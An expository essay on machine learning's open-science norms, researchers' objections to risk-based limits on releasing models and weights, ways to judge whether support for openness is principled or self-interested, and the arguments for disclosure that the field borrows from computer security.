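# Open science and machine learning researchers' resistance to risk-based limits on publication and release

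## How machine learning research is shared, and the limits proposed on grounds of risk

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which systems learn rules from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. Researchers in the field, both at universities and at companies such as Google and OpenAI, expect one another to share their papers and code freely, and often the finished systems too. Since 2019, some laboratories and conferences have made or proposed risk-based limits, which are exceptions to this practice for results that might help someone do harm. Commercial secrecy is different because its purpose is to protect a competitive position, but outsiders often cannot tell which of the two reasons explains why a model can't be downloaded. Many researchers have objected to risk-based limits, and understanding their objections requires some knowledge of how the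 field shares its work and what researchers gain by sharing.

### Papers, code, data and weights

Researchers can share four things from a typical machine learning project. The paper, usually around eight pages, describes a change to a familiar technique and reports how well the resulting system does on standard tests. The code runs the experiment. The data are the texts, images or other examples the system learned from. Training produces the weights, also called parameters. *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's Oxford doctoral dissertation on attempts to govern the sharing of AI research, describes them as a very long list of numbers that set the strength of the connections in a neural network, the web of simple computing units behind most modern systems. The working model consists of these numbers and a file of code that specifies the network's structure.

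A paper tells a competent reader how to build a similar system, but the reader still has to gather data, pay for computing and get the system to work. Even with complete code, Shevlane writes, the training run can take many weeks and cost thousands of dollars or more. One estimate put the computing cost of GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI announced in 2020, at about $5 million. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Anyone who downloads a model's weights avoids this work and expense. They can run the model on their own computers and fine-tune it, which means training it further on examples of their choosing.

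There is still a sound scientific reason to share weights. Shevlane argues that the best description of a model is the model itself, because other researchers can use it to verify that it performs as its makers claim. Unlike astronomers, AI researchers build the things they study and can include them in their publications. Shevlane writes that these systems travel the world with a kind of "diplomatic immunity", because the field treats them as scientific objects rather than as potentially hazardous machines.

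People use the term "open source" loosely for AI models. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, call a model open-weight when anyone can download its parameters. They note that most models called "open source" are only open-weight, because their developers keep the training data and training process private. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, issued a definition for AI in October 2024 that asks for code, parameters and information about the data. Paris, Moon and Guo (2025), in *Opening the Scope of Openness in AI*, recount that critics complained the definition did not require the data themselves, while others accused companies of "open-washing", or advertising a model as open when its licence or missing parts make it less than open. Meta's Llama models are a common example of open-washing.

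### Credit, jobs and replication

Machine learning researchers publish mainly at conferences. The most prestigious general ones are NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. Other researchers review each submission for scientific merit, and the conference puts the accepted papers on its website. Authors usually also post the paper on arXiv, a free online archive, and upload their code and models to a repository such as GitHub. Nobody owns the ideas after publication, and authors can demand only a citation from those who use them.

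Citations and acceptances do help researchers' careers, though. Shevlane quotes a Facebook advertisement for a research scientist that asked for first-author papers at the leading conferences, and notes that both companies and universities consider publications when deciding on promotions. Reviewers look favorably on papers that link to a code repository. Companies publish heavily too, and Google's AI researchers had 178 papers accepted at NeurIPS in 2020, more than any university group. Shevlane has no firm answer for why technology companies fund such open work, but suggests that they may gain prestige, in-house expertise and models useful in their products, or may plan to stop sharing once the technology is valuable enough.

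Sharing also makes results easier to check. Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*, tried to replicate 30 highly cited studies. They reproduced, fully or in part, six of the seven articles that came with both code and data (86 per cent) and five of the fifteen that came with data alone (33 per cent). These counts are very small, and the gap may arise partly because careful researchers are more likely to share.

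Sharing code and data has quickly become more common. Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, used language models to classify 56,800 papers from five leading conferences between 2014 and 2024. Among the empirical papers, the share with open code rose from 13 to 69 per cent, and the share with both open code and open data rose from 11 to 64 per cent. Open code was already gaining about four percentage points a year before NeurIPS introduced the first reproducibility checklist in 2019, which Coakley and colleagues attribute to a broad movement toward open science rather than compliance with a rule. That seems right but incomplete, since the same rise would appear if reviewers rewarded papers for sharing code. The seven practices they tracked also did not include the release of trained weights, which most of the later disputes concern.

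Sharing has never been complete either. Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019) write in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research* that few researchers or laboratories always publish a fully runnable system, and that they often hold back details for practical and commercial reasons. Shevlane adds that Google and Facebook researchers have published work based on in-house datasets that nobody outside can obtain. People complained about these omissions long before anyone proposed a risk-based limit, but their complaints had not led to the same kind of public fight.

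### Where the expectation comes from

The idea that scientists owe their findings to everyone is much older than computing. *The Normative Structure of Science* (Merton, 1942), its classic sociological statement, describes four norms that scientists hold to be binding. These are universalism (claims are judged by impersonal standards, whoever makes them), "communism" (findings belong to the community), disinterestedness and organized skepticism. Secrecy is the chief offence against the norm of communism. Merton's example is Henry Cavendish, the eighteenth-century chemist who left important discoveries unpublished, apparently out of modesty, and whom later writers both admired and scolded. On Merton's account, scientists who suppress findings are condemned even when their motives aren't selfish, so a laboratory that withholds a model would provoke anger even if its reasons were good.

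In Merton's account, a scientist's only property in a discovery is the recognition for it, and recognition depends on publication. Scientists therefore have a reason to share besides generosity, and the reward system supports the norm of sharing by design. Hillmert (2021), in *Normative Structure of Social Science*, stresses that Merton treats even disinterestedness as a feature of the institution rather than a trait of individual scientists. Scientists who defend open publication are usually also defending the source of their own standing, and Merton would not have considered that hypocritical.

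Another tradition of openness came from software. Paris and colleagues trace it from the 1950s, when users of commercial computers could read the source code of their programs, to the free software movement of the 1980s, which responded to the rise of proprietary software by arguing that everyone should be free to run, study, modify and share code. Companies disliked the movement's politics. Supporters of "open source" kept its practices but dropped much of its philosophy, and could recommend the approach to firms as a way to make money. Machine learning developed using such software, including the widely used frameworks PyTorch and TensorFlow. Crootof (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms*, adds that early leaders of the field deliberately created its norm of openness.

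That norm was publicly tested in 2018, when Springer Nature announced a subscription journal, *Nature Machine Intelligence*. Tom Dietterich of Oregon State University organised a petition whose signatories promised not to submit to it, review for it or edit it. Retraction Watch's *Thousands boycott new Nature journal about machine learning* (2018) reported 2,160 signatures within about three days. By 15 May there were around 3,000, mostly from academic computer scientists, according to a *Science* report by Hutson that Price (2018) reproduced in *Why are AI Researchers Boycotting a New Nature Journal*. In *Boycott highlights AI's publishing rebellion*, Hutson (2018) linked the revolt to the hacker culture of early computer science. The boycott had a precedent in 2001, when the editorial board of the subscription journal *Machine Learning* resigned and founded a free one.

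Dietterich argued that paywalls and author fees shut out students and academics at poorer universities, and that free access speeds up science. The publisher replied that a selective journal costs money to run and that spreading the cost over many readers was fairer than charging a few authors. The journal launched anyway in January 2019, as Petrowicz (2019) reported in *Launch of Nature Machine Intelligence*, and soon began a trial that let authors attach executable code to their articles.

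The boycott is good evidence that the norm was real and that thousands of people would publicly support it, but weaker evidence of what they would sacrifice for it. Signatories gave up a journal with a famous name, but their field already awarded credit through conferences, and they benefited from reading and publishing for free. A commenter on Retraction Watch's report asked why scientists who had moved to Amazon or Google objected more to subscription fees than to research disappearing into corporations. The dispute was about money, and nobody claimed that the paywalled articles were dangerous.

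### The limits on offer

Shevlane borrows the term "knowledge-control regime" from Stephen Hilgartner, who studied the Human Genome Project. It means any set of rules or customs that determines who may see, use or pass on a piece of knowledge and who has duties to whom. Examples include patents, military classification and a therapist's duty of confidence. Machine learning's main regimes are conference publication and the sharing of code and models, and Shevlane observes that neither gives any specific role to risks to society.

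Proposals since 2019 try to add limits based on risk. Whittlestone and Ovadya sort them by what a laboratory releases, when, and to whom. The table follows that scheme and adds decisions made before there is anything to release, and conditions on use after release.

| Limit | What it restricts | Whom it mainly affects |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of project | The research itself: a laboratory drops or redesigns risky work at the start | The researchers who wanted to do it |
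| Pre-publication review | The decision to publish: someone checks for possible harms first | Authors, who may have to change, delay or abandon a paper |
| Delay, including coordinated disclosure | Timing: those who can build defences hear first, everyone else later | Researchers who want to build on the result now |
| Partial publication | Content: the paper appears without the weights, code or data | Anyone trying to replicate or extend it |
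| Staged release | Size and timing: small versions of a model come out before large ones | Researchers who need the strongest version |
| Structured access | Distribution: people use the model through a controlled service, or apply to study it | Users without approval, and researchers who need to look inside |
| Licence conditions | Permitted uses of a model that people can download | Mostly users who obey licences |
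| Withholding | Everything except, perhaps, the announcement | Everyone outside the laboratory |

OpenAI's "staged release" in 2019 consisted of publishing progressively larger models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the same term for releasing a model to progressively larger groups of people.

Several of these measures existed in some form by the end of 2019. Google had said that it reviewed research for potential abuse before sharing it, and OpenAI was releasing its language model GPT-2 in stages. In March of that year the Partnership on AI, a non-profit with partners from across the field, held a dinner with OpenAI where guests acted as an imaginary company's review panel and decided whether to publish inventions such as a system for finding software flaws. Leibowicz, Adler and Eckersley report in *When Is It Appropriate to Publish High-Stakes AI Research?* that review seemed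 more likely to delay a result by months or years than to suppress it, since other laboratories would probably make the same discovery. Many guests thought it was easier to prevent misuse while designing a project than after finishing it. In a short survey of 20 researchers, which the organisers called unscientific, one group favoured openness in almost all cases, another was willing to consider review before publication, and a third preferred sharing within trusted circles. The respondents did agree that any restrictions should follow common standards across the field, not each laboratory's own.

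These limits burden outsiders more than the laboratories, which keep access to any weights they withhold. Crootof notes that closed publication systematically favours large institutions over small ones. Structured access reduces this inequality but does not remove it, because some research on how models work requires the parameters themselves, which an ordinary online service does not provide.

### What the disagreement is about

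Whittlestone and Ovadya suspect that most people's disagreements about openness depend on three kinds of beliefs, although some people value openness so highly that no argument about consequences would change their minds.

Beliefs about harm come first in their account. Publication may help a criminal or a hostile state, while restriction may leave control of a powerful technology with a few rich companies and countries. Beliefs about efficacy concern whether holding back works. It achieves little if another group will soon build and release the same thing, but it may achieve a lot if the delay gives others time to prepare defences. The remaining beliefs are about future needs. Someone who thinks GPT-2 is harmless can still favour caution in releasing it, as practice for more dangerous systems, if they expect such systems soon. So two researchers can agree on every fact about a particular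 model and still disagree about its release.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the fullest official treatment of whether releasing model weights causes harm. The benefits it lists are cheaper research for groups that could never train such a model, adaptation to minority languages and specialised work, privacy for users who keep their data on their own machines, and more people looking for flaws. The risks are that users can easily remove a model's safeguards by fine-tuning, that use is hard to monitor, and that release is irreversible. A hosting site can take a model down, but copies survive elsewhere, and the developer cannot make anybody install a corrected version. The report suggests that policymakers might look at marginal risk, the harm that a release makes possible beyond what people can already do, though small additions may accumulate over successive releases.

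They also judge that the benefits of open weights may outweigh the added risk when models are not capable enough to be dangerous. Tse and colleagues repeat this judgement without the condition, in a framework meant for the most capable open models. The omission may look self-interested, because Z.AI, one of the two organisations behind the framework, releases open models. But Tse and colleagues also ask developers to set more cautious triggers for safety evaluation when they plan to release weights than when they plan to keep them private, which is inconvenient for Z.AI.

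Advocates of restriction now have a harder time showing that it works. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimated that the best closed models were less than a year ahead of the best open-weight ones, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* puts the lag at only several months. Both figures rest on measurements from 2025. If they still hold, a laboratory that withholds a model gains only a short time before open-weight models match it, and the case for withholding depends on how that time is used.

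These beliefs are hard to test, and each can be convenient for the people who hold it. Crootof describes a "pretext problem", in which an organisation may exaggerate a danger to justify secrecy that it wanted for other reasons. She proposes that laboratories be open about what a system can do and why they are withholding it, so that others can judge whether the stated reason is credible. People who object to limits may also have other motives. A doctoral student who calls a release policy futile may be right, may believe with Merton that findings belong to everyone, and may also need the model's weights for the next conference deadline. When a researcher's principles and interests support the same objection, it is unclear how an observer could tell which of them the researcher is acting on.

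## How to tell principled openness from self-interested openness

Principled openness is support for open release that would continue even if it harmed the supporter's interests. Self-interested openness is support that depends on the supporter benefiting from it, whether or not she is aware of this. A researcher can sincerely believe her case for open weights and still be self-interested in this sense, if a different job would have led her to believe the opposite. Observers have to infer her motive from what she says and does, which is difficult because supporting open release usually does machine learning researchers no harm and often helps them.

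### Measuring what an observation is worth

An observation helps to separate two explanations only if it is more probable under one than under the other. Statisticians measure this with the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observation under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other. Bayes' rule, the theorem that governs how evidence should change a belief, then takes a simple form if one writes chances as odds:

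odds after the observation = odds before it × likelihood ratio

Odds of 3 to 1 are the same as a 75 per cent chance. A likelihood ratio of 1 does not change the odds, however striking the observation is.

Suppose an observer wants to judge whether an academic whose experiments depend on open weights supports openness on principle. The numbers in this example are invented. The observer starts at even odds and then learns three things about her.

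| What the observer learns | Probability if she is principled | Probability if she is self-interested | Likelihood ratio | Chance that she is principled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | | | | 50% |
| She signs a letter against restrictions on open weights | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 | 50% |
| She objects just as strongly to commercial secrecy that benefits her | 0.6 | 0.2 | 3 | 75% |
| She withholds her own code without giving a reason | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1/3 | 50% |

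Signing the letter is the most public thing she did, but it doesn't change the odds that she is principled rather than self-interested, because she needs the weights and would probably have signed for that reason alone. The commercial secrecy she objects to might be a company's private model that her group can use and rival groups can't. In that case she is arguing against her own advantage, which a self-interested person would seldom do, so the odds rise from even to 3 to 1. Because she withholds her own code, they fall by a factor of three, back to even.

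If she had not objected to the commercial secrecy, the observer should have lowered the chance that she was principled from 50 to 33 per cent, since on the same numbers a principled researcher fails to object with probability 0.4 and a self-interested one with probability 0.8. The result also depends on the starting estimate. An observer who gave her only a 20 per cent chance of being principled would reach 43 per cent after her objection, compared with 75 per cent for the first observer. Multiplying the ratios is valid only when each observation adds something new. If she objected to the same secrecy again a week later and the observer counted it as fresh evidence, the estimate would rise from 75 to 90 per cent without justification.

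The method's main weakness is that the observer supplies the probabilities. If he thinks a self-interested researcher would object to commercial secrecy with probability 0.4 rather than 0.2, her objection raises the chance that she is principled only to 60 per cent. An observer who dislikes her conclusions can easily persuade himself that 0.4 is right. Dan Kahan, who studies how people reason about contested science, writes in Discover Magazine's *What is Motivated Reasoning?* that expert scientists are sometimes prone to motivated reasoning, and that noticing it only in one's opponents may be another case of it. The numbers may still be wrong when written down, but others can then see which ones they dispute.

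### Why asking the researcher does not settle it

A researcher's own explanation of why she supports openness is hard to rely on. Kunda (1990) reviewed the psychological research behind this problem in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*. Motivated reasoning means judging evidence in a way that favours a conclusion one wants to reach. According to Kunda, people who do this are still trying to be rational. They search their memories for facts and rules that support the conclusion, and they accept it only if they can build a case that would persuade a neutral person. They do not notice that their wish directed the search, or that a different wish would have led them to different facts. Kunda calls this an "illusion of objectivity", a phrase borrowed from earlier psychologists.

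Early studies had trouble showing that people's wishes affected how they judged evidence. Smokers found the US Surgeon General's report on the dangers of smoking less persuasive than non-smokers did, but they may already have thought smoking fairly safe. Kunda addressed this problem in a 1987 experiment by including people with no stake. Her subjects read an article claiming that caffeine was risky for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found it less convincing than women who consumed little, but only when the article described the risk as serious. Men, who presumably had the same prior beliefs about caffeine but nothing to fear from the article, showed no such difference. In a later experiment by Sherman and Kunda, readers who felt threatened by a study's conclusion rated its methods as less sound and listed fewer of its strengths. They could still tell the strong parts of the method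 from the weak ones, so the bias stayed within the limits of what was plausible.

A careful argument for openness reveals little about its author's motive, since motivated researchers make careful arguments too. A comparison like the one in the caffeine experiment would reveal more. It would need researchers who know as much about language models as the objectors do but don't need open weights, perhaps because their employer gives them a private model. If they found the case for restriction just as weak, the need for open weights would be a poor explanation of the objectors' doubts.

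Kunda concedes that most studies of how people evaluate scientific evidence also have explanations that don't involve motives, because people with different stakes usually start with different beliefs. She thinks prior beliefs cannot explain all the findings, though, since the few researchers who tried to rule them out got similar results. The same caution applies to machine learning. Academics who work with open models every day mostly see harmless uses, so they may judge the models safe from experience rather than because they want them to be safe.

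Surveys of scientists give another reason to be cautious about professed principles. Anderson, Martinson and De Vries (2007), in *Normative dissonance in science*, surveyed 3,247 early- and mid-career scientists funded by the US National Institutes of Health. The ideals that respondents espoused differed substantially from how they thought other scientists typically behaved. According to *Who Believes in the Storybook Image of the Scientist?*, these scientists saw the typical colleague as closer to secrecy and self-interest than to Merton's norms of shared findings and disinterestedness. Competitive fields showed more of this behaviour, and machine learning is surely competitive.

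These respondents were judging their colleagues, though, and may have judged too harshly. In the *Survey of open science practices and attitudes in the social sciences*, researchers consistently underestimated how many people in their discipline had ever posted data or code online, compared with respondents' self-reports. The self-reports could be too high, since people who share their data may be more willing to answer a survey about sharing. Still, a researcher who believes that everyone else hoards code may be wrong, and observers should be cautious about assuming hypocrisy.

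Agreement with a norm is hard to measure, even before comparing it with conduct. In *Why researchers cut corners*, respondents rated twenty statements about how researchers should behave, five for each of Merton's norms. Statistical analysis of the answers produced distinct groups of statements for universalism, shared findings and organised scepticism, but none for disinterestedness, the norm that matters most here.

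### Five tests

Researchers can make sincere statements and good arguments from either motive, so an observer should look for situations in which a principled researcher and a self-interested one would act differently. There are five tests of this kind, and each can give a wrong result.

The most familiar test is whether the supporter has given something up for her position. A self-interested supporter would rarely turn down a well-paid job because the company would not let her publish weights. The size of the sacrifice matters, and so does who makes it. A professor who releases a model that her students spent a year building gives up their head start more than her own. If Merton was right that recognition is a scientist's main reward, a researcher who becomes well known for refusing a salary may have gained more than she lost. A company that released a model hoping to profit and then lost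 money did not sacrifice anything for a principle, because the loss was accidental.

Another test is whether a researcher objects equally to risk-based limits and to commercial secrecy. If she believes that findings belong to everyone, or that science requires others to be able to check a result, the reason for withholding a model should make little difference to her. If she campaigns against a safety review but has never complained about her sponsor's private models, that suggests self-interest. The test works only if she gains from the commercial secrecy. An academic who needs weights loses whenever anyone withholds them, so she would probably object equally under either motive, and her doing so is little evidence of principle. A principled person may also object unequally. She may think that a company is entitled to keep what it paid for but that a government should not forbid others to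 publish. Or she may be protesting against whatever is new, since commercial omissions from papers were an old grievance by the time risk-based limits arrived.

Her own sharing is easier to check, because code and models are either available or not. But it is evidence of her motive only where nobody rewards it. Reviewers reward a link to a code repository, so she would probably provide one under either motive, and a high rate of code-sharing across the field would not show why any one person shares. Releasing the dataset that gave her group its lead would be stronger evidence. Researchers and companies can also choose what to open. According to *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025), selective use of open-science practices lets companies appear unbiased and transparent while they keep considerable power to influence findings. Withholding can also have innocent reasons,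 such as patient records in the data or an employer's refusal. In the invented example, the researcher therefore gives no reason for withholding her code.

Perhaps the best test is whether a researcher keeps the same position when her interest changes. This compares her with her earlier self, so lasting differences in temperament or training cannot explain the result. Bosten and Kleinberg (2025), in *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, suggest such a study for natural language processing (NLP), the branch of the field that deals with text, comparing what authors publish before and after they join a company. But facts change along with interests. Someone who wanted GPT-2 released in 2019 and wants a far more capable model withheld in 2026 may have applied one principle to two different models. Researchers also move to employers who already agree with them, so a new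 job often changes their interest very little. Even consistency can be self-interested, because a well-known champion of openness would find it embarrassing to recant. All these difficulties arise with the letters and reversals of companies and researchers from 2023 onwards.

The last test is whether a researcher can name evidence that would change her mind. A defender of open weights might say, for example, that she would accept limits if a controlled trial found that novices with an open model did much better at a dangerous laboratory task than novices with a search engine. Naming the result in advance makes it harder for her to find fault with the trial afterwards. Experiments by Philip Tetlock, which Kunda describes, offer some support for this. People who expected to justify their judgments to others showed less bias, but only if they learned they would have to do so before they saw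 the information. Tetlock's subjects were judging things like a simulated murder trial, so applying the result to technical policy is a guess, though a reasonable one.

People can pass this last test by naming evidence that nobody could collect, or by being vague. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, a 2024 article by seventeen researchers, argued that governments should have strong evidence of a risk before adopting highly committal policies, and proposed milestones such as research on the marginal risk of AI for each kind of harm. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) object in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that such a milestone is too vague for anyone to tell when it has been reached, and that existing work arguably meets it already.

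A principled person can also fail the test. Someone who agrees with Merton that findings belong to everyone may truthfully answer that no evidence of harm would change her mind, and Whittlestone and Ovadya suspected that some people in the field think this way. The test does detect motivated reasoning about facts fairly well.

### What a financial tie reveals

Participants in debates about AI often skip such tests and look at who pays the researcher. Medicine has the best evidence on whether that shortcut works. The Cochrane review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh and colleagues, 2017) brought together 75 papers comparing company-sponsored studies of drugs and devices with other studies. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that the product worked (95 per cent confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion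 (1.19 to 1.51). Lundh and colleagues rated the evidence as moderate quality for the first figure and low quality for the second.

Each of these figures is a likelihood ratio. If a reader thinks it equally likely that a company or someone else funded a study, learning only that the results favoured the product raises the chance that a company sponsored the study from 50 to about 56 per cent. The bias matters a great deal across thousands of studies, but one favourable result is poor evidence of who paid for the study.

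An unfavourable result can be much more informative than a favourable one about how a trial was funded. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* includes 409 trials with some company funding. The results favoured the company's product in 92.1 per cent of the trials that companies funded alone and in 80.1 per cent of those with mixed funding, so a favourable result is only about 1.15 times as probable under company funding alone. An unfavourable result is about 2.5 times as probable under mixed funding, at about 20 per cent compared with 8 per cent. Observers likewise learn little when a company's researcher praises the company's release policy, and more when she criticises it.

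The medical findings don't show that sponsored scientists bend their judgment, either. Sismondo (2021), in *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, argues that companies or their contractors design, run, analyse and write up most sponsored trials. He estimates that 70 to 75 per cent of the industry's spending on trials goes to contract research organisations rather than independent researchers. The academics named on a paper may have had little chance to influence it. The parallel in AI would be an approval process in which a company decides what its researchers may publish. An employee's silence about the risks of her employer's open models would then be evidence of the company's policy, but hardly any evidence of her own reasoning.

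Ties between machine learning research and companies are common. Bosten and Kleinberg examined 58,687 NLP papers from 2000 to 2024 and found that 27.65 per cent had at least one author with an industry affiliation, rising to more than a third in 2024. They call each of these a conflict of interest, though under their definition a person can have one without acting on it. They recommend a mandatory conflict-of-interest statement at submission, which the field's main association did not require. Counting printed affiliations also misses consulting fees, shares and past jobs. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) found that half of the social media research in top journals had ties to industry through earlier funding, collaboration or employment, and that most of these papers did not disclose them. Research with such ties tended to focus on topics other than the effects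 of platform-wide features, but this association alone cannot show whether companies steered the researchers or chose ones who already had other interests.

Disclosure has been an issue in the dispute over AI policy itself. Casper and colleagues report that five of the 2024 article's seventeen authors had undisclosed ties to for-profit companies. One was Meta's vice president of AI research, and others had co-founded firms such as Databricks and Together.ai. The article's website later noted that several authors had unlisted affiliations, without identifying them. Readers were entitled to know about these ties, whatever the authors' motives were. But the omission is weak evidence of motive. Twelve authors for whom Casper and colleagues report no undisclosed tie signed the same text, so people without a company to protect evidently found its argument persuasive.

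Researchers without company money can also be self-interested. Martinson, Crain and colleagues (2009), in *Institutions' Expectations for Researchers' Self-Funding, Federal Grant Holding and Private Industry Involvement*, note that people generally think well of public funding, but that dependence on "soft money" (temporary grants that researchers must keep winning) also creates self-interest. An academic who needs free models to produce results for her next grant application has as direct a stake in openness as many company employees.

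### Mixed motives and legitimate interests

Most supporters of openness probably have both principled and self-interested motives. *Why Companies "Democratise" Artificial Intelligence* (Osborne, 2024) studies 43 cases in which companies gave AI software projects to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects. Earlier research reviewed in the paper found that individual developers work on open-source software mostly out of personal interest, values or their own need for the software, whereas companies mainly want lower costs and influence over industry standards. Individual developers inside the companies often championed the donations, so a single release can reflect both an engineer's convictions and an executive's calculations. When Meta released Llama 2, its president of global affairs, Nick Clegg, wrote that "Openness isn't altruism" and that Meta believed it served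 the company's interest.

The definition of principled openness still applies to people with mixed motives, because it concerns whether they would support openness if they no longer gained from it. But this is usually a matter of degree. Someone may keep supporting openness after losing a few citations but not if it would end their career, and an observer who has seen only small losses can't tell how large a loss would change their mind. It is more sensible to ask how much a person would give up for openness than to classify them as either principled or self-interested.

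In other cases, the principle came before the interest. Some researchers chose academic work, or a group that publishes everything, because they valued openness, and now they depend on it. Most surveys cannot show which came first. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), for example, AI safety researchers answered questions about catastrophic risk very differently from academics and engineers. Safety work may attract worried people or make people worried, and a survey taken at one moment is consistent with both. A researcher's history is more useful because it can show, for example, that she gave up a higher salary to work in the open before she had any stake in open weights.

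Self-interest is hardest to judge when it is also a good reason for openness. An academic who says she needs model weights to study how models work is both describing her own interest and making an argument about the public interest. Discounting that argument because she would benefit would be a mistake, since the people who know how restrictions affect research are mostly the people harmed by them.

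An offer of structured access separates some of these motives. Suppose a researcher has called for a model's weights to be published, and the laboratory keeps them private but gives her everything she needs for her experiments. If she then stops calling for publication, she may have cared only about her own work, or she may have valued openness as a means to good research and be content with another means. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (Smith, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found that participants in a workshop on responsible openness disagreed about whether openness is an end or a means. A more revealing test is whether she asks for the same access for less famous groups that compete with hers. Someone who cares about research in general would, while someone who cares about her own lead has a reason not to.

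### The same tests for those who withhold

The two sides in debates about AI risk accuse each other of hidden motives. *Why They Disagree* (2025) sorts the arguments of speakers on AI risk into chains of reasoning. Six speakers argued that researchers and institutions avoid unsettling risks through motivated thinking, self-censorship or denial. Another argued that talk of existential risk expresses men's anxiety about losing status to machines smarter than they are. Neither accusation is convincing until the accuser describes what the other side would do differently if the accusation were false.

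A laboratory is likely to announce that a model is too dangerous to release whether it is worried about misuse or protecting its business, so the likelihood ratio is again close to 1. The table lists conduct that would be more informative.

| Test | Conduct that is more probable if the worry is real | What can mislead the observer |
|---|---|---|
| Paying a cost | The laboratory gives up a release or product that would have been profitable | Praise for responsibility, or press attention, may repay the loss |
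| Treating the two kinds of secrecy alike | It states which details it withholds for safety and which for business, and defends both | It can file business secrets under safety |
| Its own conduct | It restricts its own use and sale of the capability that it calls dangerous | Selling access through a monitored service may be safer than publishing weights, so sales alone do not prove a pretext |
| A change of interest | It keeps withholding when release would help it commercially | Once rivals publish equivalent models, withholding protects nobody, so an honest laboratory might release too |
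| Naming evidence | It announces in advance which findings would lead it to release | It can choose conditions that it never expects to meet |

Observers can apply most of these tests only if the laboratory shares some information. Crootof proposes that laboratories state their reasons for withholding, which would provide some of it. If the reasons fail what she calls the "laugh test", colleagues can criticise them in public. This criticism would also help the field work out which reasons are acceptable.

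Company history also gives some evidence of mixed motives. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) lists companies' incentives to study safety and notes that values could lead them to do more than those incentives would predict. Reducing large-scale AI risks was an important motivation for founding each of the three leading AI companies. That history makes sincere concern initially more plausible, but it describes the founders' aims before their companies had much to sell, so it explains less about decisions made after they did.

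Advocates of restriction outside the companies also have interests. Casper and colleagues set out fifteen regulatory goals that would help governments identify and study AI risks, and AI safety researchers do this kind of study. Calls for action from people with careers in risk research therefore deserve the same scrutiny as calls for delay from people with industry ties. Observers could also ask Casper and colleagues what finding would persuade them that a proposed rule was unnecessary.

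### Motive and truth

None of these tests can show whether open release is dangerous, because a claim about what will happen if people can download a model is true or false regardless of who makes it. Even if everyone who objected to the withholding of GPT-2 had been purely self-interested, that would not have helped settle how much harm the model could do. Self-interest is a reason to check someone's argument, but it is not enough to reject it.

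Casper and colleagues come close to this error when they print three unattributed statements that the evidence is too uncertain to justify action, and invite readers to guess which came from the recent debate on AI and which from defenders of tobacco and fossil fuels. The AI statement, from a 2024 letter by members of Congress, sounds like the other two, which date from 1965 and 1990. But an honest person who doubts the evidence and a lobbyist who wants delay would say much the same thing, so the resemblance is weak evidence of motive. Casper and colleagues do warn against drawing conclusions from quotations out of context, and their historical cases are a good reason to examine such claims closely. The claims about tobacco were wrong because tobacco causes cancer, which took medical research to establish.

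Motive matters when the audience cannot check a claim for itself. Cochrane found that company-sponsored studies did no worse than others on most standard measures of method, and better on blinding, which means hiding from participants or researchers who receives the treatment. A careful reader would often have found nothing wrong with those studies, so the sponsor's identity gave the reader information that the methods section did not. The audience must also trust a laboratory's report on a model that nobody else may examine, or a hosting company's assurance that it has seen no misuse of the models on its site, and the motives of the people making these claims affect how much trust is reasonable. Much of the public case for openness does not depend on trust in this way. For instance, outsiders can use the record of computer security to test the claim that flaws come to light faster when more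 people can inspect a system.

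## Arguments for openness taken from computer security

People who defend the open release of AI models often borrow arguments from computer security, where disputes about secrecy go back to nineteenth-century military ciphers. Most security researchers came to favour disclosure for good reasons. Whether those reasons apply to trained models depends mainly on what people can do about a danger once it is public.

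### From ciphers to disclosure deadlines

Cryptographers still follow a principle that Auguste Kerckhoffs set out in an 1883 paper on military ciphers, which is that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. The mathematician Claude Shannon put it as "the enemy knows the system". An army that loses a key can choose a new one, but an army that relies on a hidden design has to replace all its equipment once the enemy captures one machine. Security experts call reliance on a hidden design "security through obscurity" and consider it weak, although secrecy can usefully supplement other defences.

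Kerckhoffs wanted designers to assume that their secrets would leak, which is different from telling them to publish. The case for publishing comes from later experience with software. Schneier (2001), a cryptographer who had founded a security company, recounts that people who found a vulnerability (a programming mistake that lets an attacker in) at first told only the company that made the product. From 1988 a clearinghouse called CERT checked these reports, alerted the companies and published the details once a repair existed. Because CERT waited for the repair, the companies had no reason to hurry. Many flaws remained open for years, and some companies threatened the researchers who found them.

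Frustrated researchers turned to full disclosure, posting every detail of a flaw on public mailing lists. Embarrassed companies then repaired their products quickly. Schneier judged that full disclosure had helped much more than it hurt, though he gave no figures. Criminals also read the lists, and in October 2001 Scott Culp, who managed Microsoft's security response centre, called the practice "information anarchy". He pointed out that several recent worms had exploited flaws for which researchers had published instructions.

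Reactions to Culp were partly about motive. Raymond (2001), in *If you can't stand the heat*, called Culp's essay "transparently self-serving" and blamed the worms on Microsoft's careless engineering. Schneier also thought Microsoft's motives were obvious, because suppressing information is easier than fixing products. But he admitted that researchers often publish flaws for publicity or to sell their services, and added that "a non-altruistic motive does not mean that the information is bad".

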